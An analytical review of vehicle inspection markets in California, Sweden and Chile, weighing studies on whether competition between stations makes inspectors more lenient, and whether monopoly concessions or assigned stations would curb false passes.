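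Roadside results are better evidence because the stations do not control them. According to slides from the Bureau of Automotive Repair, cars certified by STAR stations failed at the roadside less often than cars certified elsewhere. Cars from stations with follow-up scores of 0.9 or more also did better than cars from low-scoring stations, which suggests that the score now works better than it did in Sanders and Sandler's older data. Cars from stations that later lost their licences did worse, so the state seems to have been punishing the right stations. But these comparisons can't separate the effect of good inspectors from that of careful owners, and the bureau is assessing its own programme.

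The statewide roadside failure rate, adjusted for the age of the cars, fell from 19 percent in 2018 to 14 percent in 2025, while the failure rate at stations hardly changed. The bureau takes the narrower gap between the two rates as a sign of improvement. Most of the drop had happened by 2022, and the roadside rate was about 14 percent in both that year and 2023.

Old cars still fail roadside tests much more often than station tests. Eight-year-old cars failed about 4 percent of station tests and 5 percent of roadside tests, while 25-year-old cars failed 15 percent and 34 percent. The gap for the 25-year-old cars is proportionally about as large as the one Hubbard estimated for the early 1990s. As in his comparison, leniency may not explain the whole gap, especially since roadside tests are voluntary and shorter.

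### Did the repairs clean the air?

Stricter inspection improves the air only if it leads to repairs. To look for this effect, Sanders and Sandler used the number of final retests of failed cars in each Californian county over the previous 90 days as a stand-in for repairs. They compared these counts with air-monitor readings from 1998 to 2009, adjusting for weather, statewide changes and each county's own trend. Registration dates largely determine when a car is due for inspection, so the number of retests should vary for reasons unrelated to that week's pollution.

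Their estimates for 1,000 additional retests, in parts per billion, were:

| Pollutant and model | Cars of about 1985 or older | Newer cars |
|---|---:|---:|
| Carbon monoxide, basic model | −14.4 | −4.2 |
| Carbon monoxide, allowing for station quality | −46.6 | +0.1 |
| Nitrogen oxides, basic model | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Nitrogen oxides, allowing for station quality | −3.7 | −0.4 |

Carbon monoxide averaged 552 parts per billion and nitrogen oxides averaged 26. The rows that account for station quality show the effect in a county with stations of average quality. Retests of older cars brought no improvement in counties with very poor stations, as one would expect if many of those retests were shams.

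According to the abstract, repairs of newer cars had no economically significant effect. The carbon monoxide results support this, but repairs of older cars reduced nitrogen oxides more than repairs of newer ones only in the model that allows for station quality. In the basic model, repairs of newer cars reduced nitrogen oxides at least as much. The paper's introduction gives reductions for older cars of 26 parts per billion of carbon monoxide and 1.9 of nitrogen oxides, which do not match its results tables and overstate the basic estimates. The same two figures appear in the introduction to Sanders and Sandler's 2017 working paper.

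Without the adjustment for county trends, the estimate changes sign, and more retests of old cars were associated with dirtier air. Sanders and Sandler offer the reasonable explanation that counties with improving air were also losing their old cars and so had fewer to retest. Still, the estimate deserves some caution because it depends so heavily on one adjustment. They found almost no effect on ozone, a main component of the smog that the programme was supposed to reduce.

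They then simulated STAR by moving retests of older cars in 2009 from stations that would have missed its standards to stations that would have met them. Average carbon monoxide fell by only about 1 percent, from 363.9 to 360.5 parts per billion. An ideal programme that could identify the stations doing good work at the time would have reduced it by about three times as much. But the simulation held each station's testing practices fixed. If STAR makes lenient stations stricter because they want the cars directed to STAR stations, its real effect could be larger.

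Even a small effect might justify the cost of directing cars to test-only stations. The carbon monoxide reduction would have prevented an estimated 0.64 infant deaths a year, a benefit valued at about $4.9 million. If fine particles also harm infants as much as some studies suggest, the benefit would rise by about $125 million. The estimated costs were less than half a million dollars for administration and, if drivers of directed cars had to travel ten minutes more, about $14.5 million for their time.

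The potential gains have shrunk since 2009 because most of the cars behind the main results are gone. Cars of model years 1976 to 1985 accounted for about 52,000 first tests in 2025, fewer than one in 200. The state now has the authority to set up a contracted inspection network for cars of model year 1995 or older, and is consulting the public and the industry on its design. The bureau expects the network to reduce frauds such as substituting another car's exhaust. It would cover about 3 percent of first tests, and newer cars would still go to competing stations.

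## Competition after Sweden ended its state monopoly

In July 2010, Sweden ended a state-controlled company's monopoly on vehicle inspection and let private firms compete for drivers, whereas California is considering taking its oldest cars away from competing stations. Swedish stations may not repair cars, and two government agencies oversee them, so the reform shows whether competition makes inspectors more lenient even under rules designed to prevent leniency. A study by Habte and the economist Håkan Holm, included in Habte's *Essays on competition and consumer choice* (2018), found that stations were more likely to pass a car when they had more competitors. Habte and Holm published a revised version in 2022, with larger estimates of the effect.

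Swedish inspections cover brakes, steering, wheels and other aspects of roadworthiness as well as emissions. At the time of the study, a private car had its first inspection at three years old, its second at five, and one every year after that.

### Strict rules, few checks

Parliament expected competition to lower prices and improve choice and quality without weakening road safety or environmental standards, according to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Re-regulation of the vehicle inspection market* (2021). Few firms entered at first, so the government broke up the old monopoly, AB Svensk Bilprovning. About 70 of its stations went to a private firm, Opus, in 2012. The state kept about 90, and Bilprovning's other owners, mainly insurers and motoring associations, took about 55. By August 2015, eight firms ran 422 stations, up from 190 stations five years earlier.

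An inspection firm needs accreditation from Swedac, the national accreditation board, which checks its equipment, its technicians' competence and its managers' character. The firm may not repair or service vehicles that need inspection, or depend on anyone who does. Norway and Finland let garages inspect cars, according to the auditors' full report, which is annexed to the Swedish government's reply, *Riksrevisionens rapport om omregleringen av besiktningsmarknaden för fordon* (Regeringen, 2021). The Swedish Transport Agency writes the test rules and can make spot checks.

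The auditors called the Transport Agency's supervision almost non-existent, although Habte and Holm describe the market as closely monitored. The agency had the equivalent of 5.5 full-time staff on this work in 2011 and one in 2020. It made 79 spot checks in 2012, 46 of them in person, and seven in 2018, one of them in person. It had no power to punish a station. Swedac, which could withdraw a station's accreditation, still made nearly 200 visits a year. But it could not use test results to choose which stations to visit, because the Transport Agency held the results and refused in 2018 to share them, citing secrecy.

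The Swedish government accepted part of this criticism but argued that supervision should be judged by how well inspection works, not by the number of checks. That is reasonable only if the agency has another way to find out whether inspectors pass faulty cars. The agency's yearly market reports track matters such as prices and access. *Rapport om fordonsbesiktningsmarknaden 2024* (Andersson, Bahaddin and colleagues, 2025) still describes these reports as part of the agency's supervision.

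### More competitors, more passes

Habte and Holm had monthly pass rates for every station in Sweden from July 2010 to August 2015, covering 22.5 million inspections. To decide which stations competed, they calculated how far 458,405 car owners had travelled by road to the station they chose. The median was 14 kilometres. Habte and Holm counted two stations as competitors if they were less than 28 kilometres apart, twice the median, because the areas they drew customers from would overlap. The average station had 2.5 competitors at the end of 2010 and 8.7 by August 2015.

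Raw pass rates did not rise steadily with competition. Local monopolies passed 70.8 percent of cars, stations with one to three competitors passed 69.6 percent, and those with ten or more passed 73.3 percent. The cars may also have differed between stations. Habte and Holm suspected that stations preferred to open where cars were in poor condition, because each failure brings in a fee for a retest. This would make competition appear to produce stricter inspections than it does.

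They therefore made the comparison that the main New York estimates lacked, following each station as its number of competitors changed. In simplified form, the equation in the published version is

pass rate = β × log(number of competitors) + the station's permanent effect + the effects of the year and month + the effects of local income, car age and owners' age + chance

The permanent effect covers lasting differences between locations, and the logarithm means that a second competitor matters more than a tenth.

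This method still fails if something that changes over time affects both the number of stations and the condition of the cars. Habte and Holm addressed the problem with an instrument, a variable that should affect the pass rate only through competition. They used the municipality's population, and in the published version also its population density, because stations that can sell only inspections open where there are many drivers.

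| Version and method | Effect of a fourth competitor on the pass rate | Extra passes per 1,000 inspections |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2018, same station over time | +0.43 percentage points | 4 |
| 2018, with instrument | +0.42 percentage points | 4 |
| 2022, same station over time | +0.8 percent, or about 0.57 points | 6 |
| 2022, with instrument | +1.92 percent, or about 1.4 points | 14 |

The published version reports its effects in percent, not percentage points. The thesis supports the table's conversion between the two. Its estimate, using a logarithm and market areas that vary with how far local drivers travel, is 0.66 percentage points. That is 0.93 percent of the average pass rate, close to the published figure of 0.92 percent for such areas.

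About 291 of every 1,000 cars failed, so six extra passes per 1,000 mean that about one in 50 failures became a pass. If every station in the country had gained a fourth competitor, about 25,000 more cars a year would have passed. The effect is several times the 0.09 percentage points that Bennett and colleagues found in New York, but they counted only competitors within two blocks.

The largest estimate of competition's effect is hard to believe. The median number of competitors rose from one to four during the study. For a station with that increase, the published estimates imply that the pass rate rose by about 2.7 percentage points without the instrument and 6.6 points with it. The national average rose by only 1.8 points, from 71.1 to 72.9 percent, or perhaps 2.6 points after a rough allowance for the different months covered in the first and last years. The 6.6-point estimate could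 be right only if something else, such as stricter rules or worse cars, had pushed pass rates down by several points.

The instruments may be flawed. A growing town attracts inspection stations, but it may also attract younger people with better jobs and newer cars. Population would then raise the pass rate independently of competition. Habte and Holm adjusted for the typical age of cars and for income in each municipality, but lacked these details for each car inspected. Their statistical check compares the instruments with each other, so it would probably miss a flaw that population and density share. The estimates of four to six extra passes per 1,000 are more credible.

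### Leniency, fairness or different cars?

Even those estimates may not measure leniency alone, because a new competitor can change which cars a station tests. Hubbard found in Fresno that drivers whose cars had failed were more likely to switch stations, and that their cars were more likely to fail again. Suppose a Swedish station tests 1,000 cars a year. The 300 that failed the year before have a 40 percent chance of failing again, and the other 700 have a 25 percent chance of failing. The station fails 295 cars, or 29.5 percent. A competitor then opens and attracts 20 percent of the drivers whose cars had failed the year before and 10 percent of the rest. The first station now tests 870 cars and fails about 253 of them, or 29.1 percent. Its pass rate has risen by 0.4 points, as much as in the thesis estimates, though its inspectors are as strict as before.

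In this example, the new station would get the worse cars and have a lower pass rate. New stations in Sweden did have a pass rate 0.84 points lower than established ones. The example's numbers are invented and the real gap could have other causes, but Habte and Holm's comparison does not rule out this explanation. Following all the cars in a district before and after a new station opened would have been more convincing, because it would still count drivers who switched stations.

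A higher pass rate could also mean that stations had stopped failing sound cars. Swedish stations can't sell repairs, but they do sell retests, and 92 percent of failed cars pass the retest. Habte and Holm's own theoretical model allows for this. It predicts that each station will choose

failure rate = *t* ÷ (*n* × *r*) − (*p* − *c*) ÷ (*r* − *w*)

where *n* is the number of stations, *t* is drivers' cost of travel, *p* and *r* are the fees for an inspection and a retest, and *c* and *w* are what each costs the station. With more stations, the first term shrinks and the failure rate falls, because income from retests matters less to a station than the customers it could win. But the condition of the cars appears nowhere in the formula. The model predicts that competition lowers the failure rate whether the monopolist was failing the right number of cars or too many.

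Habte and Holm tested whether their result arose only because monopoly stations failed cars needlessly. In the thesis, they left out stations with no competitor, and the effect shrank only slightly. In the published version, they adjusted for monopoly instead, and the effect grew. So monopolies alone don't explain the result, though stations with one or two competitors might also fail cars needlessly.

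Milder judgement is a plausible explanation for the extra passes because the Swedish system gives inspectors some discretion. An inspector must pass a car whose faults are trivial. If a fault is simple, he can tell the owner to fix it without coming back. Only a more serious fault requires a retest. Whether a worn part is a simple fault or a serious one is partly a matter of opinion, and some of the milder decisions may be right. The study did not compare station results with independent inspections of the same cars, so it can't show how many of the extra passes were mistakes.

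Owners may also have prepared their cars better, but this would matter only if preparation improved more where the number of stations was rising, because Habte and Holm's adjustments for the year remove any improvement common to the whole country. Pass rates were highest in August, and the thesis suggests that warm weather might make technicians more lenient. In *Mining for mood effect in the field*, Samahita and Holm later examined 46 million Swedish and English inspections and found little evidence that inspectors were more lenient on sunny days, on Fridays or after unexpected football wins. The seasonal pattern is more likely due to differences in the cars.

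None of this evidence shows outright fraud. Fewer unjustified failures or a change in customers would make the study's estimates of the effect of competition on "fraudulent passes" too high, so the published version goes too far in suggesting that they be treated as a lower bound. The study still gives some reason to think that competition can weaken inspection even when stations have no repair business to protect. A returning customer was worth only another inspection fee, which averaged 394 kronor, but would need an inspection every year.

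Free pricing did not remove the incentive to be lenient either. Swedish firms may set their own prices, but chains appear to set them centrally, so a manager facing a new competitor can't easily offer a discount. The manager can, however, change how strictly technicians judge cars or open on Saturdays.

### What drivers gained

Habte found that stations did compete in this more useful way. In the thesis, Habte used monthly records from March 2012 to May 2015, with population again as an instrument, and estimated that stations with more or closer competitors opened for longer and were more likely to open at weekends.

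Habte (2018), in *Deregulation, choice and competition in the motor vehicle inspection market*, estimated from drivers' choices of station that they would pay 41 kronor to avoid one extra kilometre of travel. On this basis, the stations that opened after the monopoly ended were worth about 100 kronor to the average driver.

The auditors counted 526 stations in 2019, up from 186 in 2010. The number of cars per station fell 60 percent, from 23,279 to 9,274, although the audit's list of main findings gives the drop as 40 percent. Most of the new stations were in or near cities. Greater Stockholm went from 26 stations to 90, while 21 of the 67 local labour markets with stations gained none. In 2020 the state company withdrew mobile stations that had visited seven remote places for a few weeks a year. For the 9,600 owners who had relied on them, the average distance to a station rose from 25.6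 to 76.4 kilometres.

Prices rose, although parliament had expected them to fall. Between 2010 and 2019 the average price of an inspection rose by 56 percent and that of a retest by 37 percent, while consumer prices rose by 10 percent. At that average increase, an inspection that cost 300 kronor in 2010 would have cost 468 kronor in 2019, which is 138 kronor more than if its price had risen only with inflation. That difference is larger than the 100 kronor that Habte estimated drivers had gained from better access, though the estimate leaves out longer opening hours and the stations that opened later.

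Better service probably caused part of the price increase. The auditors suggest that evening appointments, drop-in inspections and many new premises raised firms' costs. *Bilprovningen* (Arkeby 2026), a critical report for the think tank Tiden, puts more weight on weak national competition, high barriers to entry and drivers' legal obligation to buy inspections. Three firms descended from the old monopoly still did about 75 percent of inspections in 2019. Nobody knows what the monopoly would have charged by then, so the increase can't simply be attributed to competition.

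The auditors declined to give an overall verdict on quality. The failure rate fell from 29 to 24 percent over the same period, but they noted that it depends on the test rules and the condition of the cars as well as on the inspectors. For example, a change to the emissions rules in 2018 may have reduced the number of faults recorded. Complaints about inspection firms rose, but complaints are a poor measure of leniency because drivers have no reason to complain about a pass they didn't deserve. The Swedish Transport Agency's market report, *Fordonsbesiktningsmarknaden 2020*, concludes that firms inspected vehicles in largely the same way as before the reform, but inspectors can follow the same procedure and still judge faults less strictly.

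Denmark began a similar reform in 2005, when it let private firms inspect vehicles and privatised its state monopoly, and it abolished maximum prices in 2007. The Swedish auditors counted 55 active Danish firms in 2005 and 162 in 2013, compared with ten in Sweden in 2019, so Denmark attracted far more new businesses. According to the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Danish motor vehicle inspection market*, consultants evaluated the reform from the consumer's perspective, covering 2004 to 2013. That perspective suits questions of price and convenience better than questions of leniency, because drivers are satisfied when their vehicles pass undeservedly.

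## What a second inspector changed in Chile

Habte and Holm could not tell whether Swedish stations had become more lenient or had lost their worst cars to new competitors. In Chile, Barahona and colleagues could follow individual cars because a number plate stays with one vehicle for life. Their April 2026 working paper compares the same cars at the same stations before and after a competitor opened nearby. Older cars became much more likely to pass. Barahona and colleagues argue that each local market should have only one inspection firm.

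### Competing once on price

After its first two years, a Chilean car needs an annual inspection. *Smog-Checks and Local Air Pollution* (Salas 2018) describes the procedure. The station checks lights, wheel alignment, brakes and suspension, then emissions. A car that emits visible smoke fails at once. Any other car gets a tailpipe test, and the equipment sends the readings straight to the transport ministry. The owner of a failed car usually has about two weeks to bring it back for a cheaper retest. Owners can't renew their annual driving permit for the car without a certificate. If they drive without a permit, they are fined roughly $115 to $230 and lose the car until the paperwork is in order. The ministry estimates that about 10 percent of vehicles are still on the road without a valid inspection.

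Private firms run the stations and may only inspect vehicles there. They can't repair cars, sell parts, advertise or offer promotions. The ministry decides how many stations a town will have and invites firms to bid for concessions, which usually last ten years. Among the bidders that meet a technical standard, the one offering the lowest inspection price wins, and its bid becomes the price cap. When Barahona and colleagues checked 146 stations, all but five charged the capped price. Firms therefore compete on price only when they bid for the contract. After that, they can attract drivers only by other means, such as a shorter wait or an easier pass.

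Supervision is much heavier than in Sweden. Officials visit each station about once a week without warning, sometimes following a car through the whole inspection, and the ministry rotates them so that they don't become too friendly with the staff. There are still signs of fraud. Von Dessauer (2020), in *Behind the Mist of Corruption*, plotted the exhaust readings of two 1998 models, the Hyundai Accent and the Suzuki Esteem. An unusual number of readings fell just below the legal limit, as Pierce and Snyder also found in New York. Many others were close to zero, possibly because the sample was diluted or came from a donor car.

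### Thirteen towns with a new competitor

Barahona and colleagues left out Santiago and divided the rest of the country into 63 local markets, treating towns less than two kilometres apart as one. In 2023, 38 of the 59 markets then active had a single firm. Between 2015 and 2024 the ministry added firms to 13 markets, mainly because the number of vehicles had grown. The main data are more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old. In simplified form, the equation is

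probability of passing = the effect of the time before or after the competitor opened + the car's permanent effect + the station's permanent effect + the station's own trend + the effects of the month and the car's age + chance

Unlike the Swedish study, the equation includes a permanent effect for each car. This compares each car with its own record, so a station can't look more lenient just because its worst cars have gone elsewhere. The equation uses only first inspections at stations that were already open, and 49 markets without a new firm serve as the comparison.

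A year before the competitor opened, 90 percent of these older cars passed the emissions check. After it opened, the pass rate was about 5 percentage points higher, so stations failed roughly 5 cars in 100 instead of 10. The pass rate for the safety checks also rose by about 5 points, and the share of cars that passed the whole inspection rose by nearly 10 points.

Pass rates began to rise about two quarters before the new station opened and leveled off about a year after. Barahona and colleagues suggest that the existing stations, which knew that a competitor was coming, were building a reputation for easy passes. This is plausible because customers come only once a year, so a station that waited until the opening would have little time to make an impression. But other changes shortly before the opening, such as new test equipment, could also produce an early rise.

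Vallenar, a small town 337 miles north of Santiago, had one inspection station until March 2017. When a second opened, the first station's weekly pass rate rose sharply, and the two stations' rates soon settled at the same higher level.

About a fifth of the vehicles in the 13 markets used the new station at least once. Pass rates rose by similar amounts for these vehicles and for those that stayed with their old station. If the existing stations had merely lost the vehicles most likely to fail, the ones that stayed should not have become more likely to pass.

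### Why one station can stay honest when two may not

Barahona and colleagues explain the result with a model in which two stations charge the same capped price and each decides whether to be honest or lenient. A lenient station passes every car but risks a penalty. Drivers know which station is lenient, and they dislike queues.

Suppose a town has two stations with one inspection line each. The price minus the cost of the test is 0.5. Drivers expect an honest inspection to cost them between 0 and 1 in repairs, with every amount equally common. The crowding cost is 1, so a driver's cost of queuing equals the share of the town's drivers who use his station.

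If one station is honest and the other lenient, drivers with low expected repair costs choose the honest one for its shorter queue. Let *x* be the share who do. The driver on the borderline then expects repairs of *x*, and he doesn't mind which station he uses when

*x* (repairs) + *x* (honest station's queue) = 1 − *x* (lenient station's queue)

This gives *x* = 1/3, so the honest station keeps a third of the customers and the lenient one gets two thirds. The lenient station doesn't get them all because its queue becomes too long.

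Each station's income then depends on what both stations do. Here *c* is the expected penalty for each car a lenient station inspects.

| This station | Income if the competitor is honest | Income if the competitor is lenient |
|---|---:|---:|
| Honest | 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.250 | 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.167 |
| Lenient | (0.5 − *c*) × 2/3 | (0.5 − *c*) × 1/2 |

Against an honest competitor, a station earns more by cheating if (0.5 − *c*) × 2/3 is more than 0.250, which means the penalty *c* is below 0.125, or 25 percent of the price. Against a lenient competitor, it earns more by cheating if the penalty is below 0.167, or 33 percent of the price. Whatever its competitor does, a station will therefore cheat if the penalty is below 25 percent and stay honest if it is above 33 percent. Between these levels, it does best to copy the other station, so the town could end up with two honest stations or two lenient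 ones.

Two honest stations earn more than two lenient ones, because each gets half the customers either way and only lenient stations face a penalty. But neither station can be sure the other will be honest. A station that thinks its competitor is equally likely to be honest or lenient will prefer to be lenient if the penalty is below about 29 percent of the price.

These penalties are high compared with actual enforcement. If losing its concession would cost a station five years' income, a 5 percent chance of losing it each year makes the expected penalty 25 percent of annual income. Over ten years the ministry revoked three concessions for issuing certificates without inspecting the vehicles. All three were outside Santiago, and the ministry had put 59 concessions out to tender in those areas, so the average risk there was about 0.5 percent a year. Stations that cheated blatantly presumably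 ran a higher risk.

A monopolist has no such incentive, because every driver in town has to use it anyway. Passing a dirty car wins it no customers and exposes it to a penalty, so in the model even a tiny penalty is enough to deter it from cheating.

This conclusion depends on the station having nothing to sell except inspections at the capped price. Barahona and colleagues accept that a monopolist's employee might take a bribe, and they treat honesty as the owner's effort to prevent this. A monopolist has no need to be lenient to win customers, but he could still sell passes himself, and the model leaves this out. Drivers facing a large repair bill would pay well over the capped price to avoid it, as drivers in Mexico City did, and no competitor would push the bribe down.

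Honesty is harder to maintain when three stations share the same two lines. If all three are honest, each has a third of the customers. One that turned lenient would attract 54 percent, increasing its business by more than 60 percent, compared with an increase of only a third for the cheat in the two-station town. All three will stay honest only if the penalty is above 38 percent of the price.

But more competition doesn't always mean more cheating. An honest station with two lenient competitors keeps 23 percent of the customers, not far below an equal third. It therefore stays honest once the penalty reaches about 31 percent of the price, slightly less than the 33 percent needed in the two-station town. When the penalty is between 31 and 38 percent, two stations cheat and one does not. So leniency could rise with the first few competitors and then fall a little as more arrive.

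### How much depends on the first competitor?

To see whether the first competitor mattered most, Barahona and colleagues estimated pass rates by the number of firms in the market. They found a large increase when a monopoly ended and much smaller ones after that. For emissions checks on cars more than ten years old, the step from one firm to two was worth about 5 points. They also made separate estimates by the age of the car:

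| Firms in the market | Cars under 5 years old | 5 to 10 | 10 to 15 | 15 to 20 | Over 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two | +0.5 | +1.2 | +2.4 | +6.0 | +5.6 |
| Three | +0.7 | +1.6 | +2.7 | +6.8 | +6.8 |
| Four or more | +0.6 | +1.8 | +3.8 | +9.1 | +9.5 |

The figures are percentage points above the monopoly pass rate. The effect is concentrated in old cars, as expected, since few newer cars fail. In every age group, a second firm raises the pass rate more than a third firm does.

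However, only two of the 13 markets, Vallenar and Los Andes, had been monopolies before the new firm arrived, so the estimated effect of ending a monopoly is based on only those two towns. Of the other markets, nine already had two firms and two had three.

It is also hard to reconcile with the average rise of 5 points across all 13 markets. In the table, a third firm adds only about one point even for the oldest cars. If all 13 markets had matched these estimates, the average rise for those cars would have been about 2 points, and less for cars aged 10 to 15. Part of the gap may arise because the table's estimates count the last few months before an opening, when stations were already becoming more lenient, as part of the less competitive period, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than half. Either additional competitors have a larger effect than the table shows, or the 5-point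 average is too high. The evidence that new competitors raised pass rates is stronger than the evidence that the first one did most of the damage.

The estimated effect also depends on fitting a trend to each station, and was smaller and less precise without one. Barahona and colleagues reasonably include the trend because test equipment wears out and local conditions change over ten years. But if the fitted trend has a station's pass rate falling by one point a year, and the rate instead stays level for three years after a competitor opens, the equation counts this as a rise of three points. The result would be more convincing if it did not need the adjustment. Two other statistical methods, designed for events at different times in different places, gave estimates similar to the main ones.

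There were only thirteen markets, and five of the openings came between December 2016 and April 2017. The calculations of statistical uncertainty account for the small number of markets, but they can't rule out that something else happened in several of those towns at about the same time.

### Why the American effects were so small

The effect in Chile is much larger than those found in the United States. Hubbard estimated 1.8 points for California, and Bennett and colleagues estimated less than 0.1 points for New York. Barahona and colleagues argue that these results are compatible with theirs because most American stations already had competitors within easy driving distance, so leniency had spread before the studies began and one more station changed little.

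To test this explanation, they applied the New York method to Santiago, which has more than 40 stations. They counted the competitors within one, two and three kilometres of each station and found no clear effect on pass rates. This result fits their explanation but does little to confirm it, because the Santiago estimates could rule out only effects larger than 3 percentage points, over 30 times the New York effect.

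The New York data fit this explanation less well. When Bennett and colleagues excluded stations with no competitor within 0.2 miles, they got a similar estimate. If the first competitor accounted for nearly all of the effect, the estimate should have shrunk. The excluded stations were not true monopolies, so this doesn't refute the explanation, but it does suggest that additional competitors in New York still had a small effect in places that already had several. In Sweden, too, the effect in Habte and Holm's thesis shrank only slightly when local monopolies were excluded.

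New York's fleet stations, which had no outside customers to lose, are better evidence for Barahona and colleagues. Pass rates at fleet and public stations differed by 4.3 points, close to the 5-point change in Chile, though the condition of the vehicles may explain part of the difference.

The type of test may also explain part of the difference. New York's results came from OBD tests and Chile's from tailpipe tests, which are easier for an inspector to influence. A new competitor might therefore have had less effect in New York even if it had ended a real monopoly.

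### Had the monopolists been too strict?

A higher pass rate is harmful only if the additional cars should have failed. A monopolist in Chile gains little by failing sound cars, because it can't sell repairs and charges a reduced fee for a retest. But it also loses little, since drivers can't go elsewhere and the penalties in the model apply only to false passes. So some of the failures that disappeared when a competitor arrived could have been careless or unjustified.

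Barahona and colleagues looked for evidence that failed inspections led to real repairs. In monopoly markets, a car that had failed was 12 points more likely to pass its next annual inspection, according to their appendix (the main text says 10), and about 4 points more likely to pass four years later. They take this as a sign of lasting repairs.

However, the method could produce these figures without any repairs, because comparing each car with its own record creates a gap by arithmetic alone. Suppose a car's condition never changes, but by chance it fails the fifth of nine annual tests. It passes the next test, so its pass rate after a failure is 100 percent. Seven tests follow a pass, and one of them is the failure, so its pass rate after a pass is only 86 percent. Failing therefore appears to make the car 14 points more likely to pass the next test. If the chance failure is equally likely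 to come in any of the first eight years, the average gap is 12.5 points, and the gap four years later is about 5. Both are very close to the published estimates. Real inspection histories are messier, but the result isn't good evidence of repairs.

The suspicious readings that von Dessauer found are better evidence that Chilean stations issued false passes, though they don't show how many of those passes competition caused. A master's thesis at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, *Delegating environmental enforcement to private agents* (2024), argues that private stations may enforce the rules less than they should even without competitors, and that competition makes this worse. If the monopolists were already too lenient, the rise after a competitor arrived understates how far the stations ended up from honest testing.

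The thesis also reports that firms learned how to distort their pass rates and carried the practice over to unrelated markets. Some stations in the comparison group may therefore have become more lenient too, which would make the effect of competition look too small. A firm that had learned to cheat in one town might also continue to do so in another where it was the only operator, although under the model it would have no reason to.

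Officials could settle much of this with covert audits of both monopolists and competing stations. The audits would need to include sound cars as well as faulty ones, because officials can't tell whether an inspector is too strict by sending only cars that should fail.

### Effects on air, accidents and waiting times

Barahona and colleagues used hourly measurements of fine particles to test whether the additional passes made the air dirtier. They excluded southern Chile, where wood stoves produce almost all of this pollution. That left 17 markets, seven of which had gained a firm, with Santiago added for comparison. Fine particles rose by about 20 percent after a competitor arrived.

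This figure is too high to be a believable effect of inspections. If vehicles cause a third of a town's fine particles, their emissions would have to rise by 60 percent to raise the total by 20 percent. But Barahona and colleagues calculate elsewhere in the paper that abolishing emissions checks would raise vehicle emissions outside Santiago by only 49 percent compared with a system of monopolies. Adding one competitor can't plausibly do more than abolishing the checks. The estimate also drifted back towards zero after two years, although pass rates stayed high and the dirty cars were presumably still on the road.

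Salas's earlier study of Santiago found a smaller effect. It matched 11 air monitors with 35 inspection stations within five kilometres, using data from 2008 to 2016. When the number of rejections rose by one standard deviation, a typical fluctuation, fine particles fell by 5.8 percent of their own standard deviation. Salas then rated the stations using California's similar-vehicle failure rate. Most of the improvement came from rejections at stations that failed at least 75 percent of the expected number of cars, while rejections at more lenient stations made almost no difference. The two studies measure different things, so their figures can't be compared directly, but Salas's result makes a modest effect on air quality more plausible than a rise of 20 percent.

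Barahona and colleagues found no sign that leniency in the safety checks caused accidents. They used police records from 2015 to 2024 and traced about 75 percent of the accident records to the station that had last inspected the vehicle. New competitors had no consistent effect on the number of vehicles in accidents or on the chance of an accident that involved mechanical failure, serious injury or death. One explanation is that an owner who is told about a safety fault, such as bad brakes, may repair it even if the car passes, whereas he has little reason to repair a fault that only pollutes the air. Accidents also have many other causes, so a small effect would be hard to detect.

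The average inspection time fell from 25 minutes by about six and a half minutes, or 26 percent. This may reflect better service or inspectors doing less. The time began to fall before the new station opened, so the extra capacity can't be the whole explanation. Officials' weekly reports show no improvement in other aspects of service, such as cleanliness, signs and the number of lines in use.

### What monopolies might be worth

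Barahona and colleagues estimate that the present system is worth its cost and that monopolies would be worth more. Their figures, per vehicle per year in 2023 dollars, are:

| Region and system | Pollution damage | Cost of inspections and repairs | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Santiago, no emissions checks | $1,146 | $0 | – |
| Santiago, current system | $968 | $50 | 3.6 |
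| Santiago, monopoly | $737 | $69 | 5.9 |
| Elsewhere, no emissions checks | $692 | $0 | – |
| Elsewhere, current system | $551 | $54 | 2.6 |
| Elsewhere, monopolies | $464 | $69 | 3.3 |

The benefit is the reduction in damage compared with having no emissions checks. After subtracting the additional cost, a switch to monopolies would be worth about $211 per vehicle in Santiago and $72 elsewhere. At 2023 inspection volumes, that comes to roughly $380 million a year in Santiago and $240 million elsewhere.

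These estimates combine the effects on pass rates by age of car with the hydrocarbon readings of cars that monopolists had passed and failed, so they don't rely on the doubtful 20 percent figure. But they assume that every rejected car is repaired until it is as clean as the cars that pass. Oliva's work on Mexico City suggests that many owners just retake the test, and Sanders and Sandler found that repairs of newer cars in California had little effect on the air. Even if emissions fell by only half as much as expected, a monopoly in Santiago would still bring about three dollars in benefits for each dollar of cost.

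The larger uncertainty is whether a monopoly in Santiago would behave as the calculation assumes. The city has more than seven million people and had at least eight firms in every year the paper reports. The estimate of how a single firm would behave there comes from much smaller places.

### One firm, or drivers who can't choose

In the April abstract, Barahona and colleagues claim that the incentive problem can "only be resolved by delegating each market to a single agent". In the July version, they dropped "A Case for Smog-Check Monopolies" from the title and wrote more cautiously in the abstract that this approach is effective. The later wording is easier to defend because, in their model, a high enough penalty would also keep two or more stations honest.

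Under monopoly delegation, firms would still compete for the contract but not for drivers. Ireland has a single national operator, while Portugal and most of Spain have local monopolies. To adopt this model, Chile would have to drop its rule that a firm can win only one concession in each regional tender.

One objection is that firms would compete less for contracts and prices would rise, but Barahona and colleagues think this unlikely. Larger contracts in Chile have attracted more bidders, and bids for stations with four or five inspection lines were about 4 percent lower than for stations with one or two. Firms that expect to cheat should also bid higher, to cover the risk of being punished. But the tenders had fewer than three bidders on average, and none covered a city the size of Santiago. A firm that loses a ten-year contract for a whole city may not be around to bid for the next one,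 and we can't tell from past tenders how much that would matter.

Service might also get worse. If the whole reduction in inspection time was a real improvement, losing it would cost drivers about $3 per inspection, which is small compared with the estimated benefits. The ministry could require the operator to keep the existing stations open so that drivers would not have to travel farther. But it would have to write into the contract, and enforce, any service that stations now provide because they compete for drivers.

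Regulatory capture is a more serious worry, and the model leaves it out by taking the penalty as given. A ministry that depends on one operator may hesitate to punish it, because closing the only station in town would leave drivers with nowhere to get a certificate. The operator would also have strong reason to lobby for a higher price or lighter supervision. Rotating the officials who visit stations would not reduce pressure on the ministry itself. A single operator would be easier to watch only if the ministry could credibly threaten to replace it.

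Barahona and colleagues suggest keeping several firms and assigning each driver to a station if monopolies are politically impossible. A station would then gain no customers by being lenient. Ministry officials told the researchers that restricting drivers' choice might be unconstitutional unless the government could show a sufficient public benefit.

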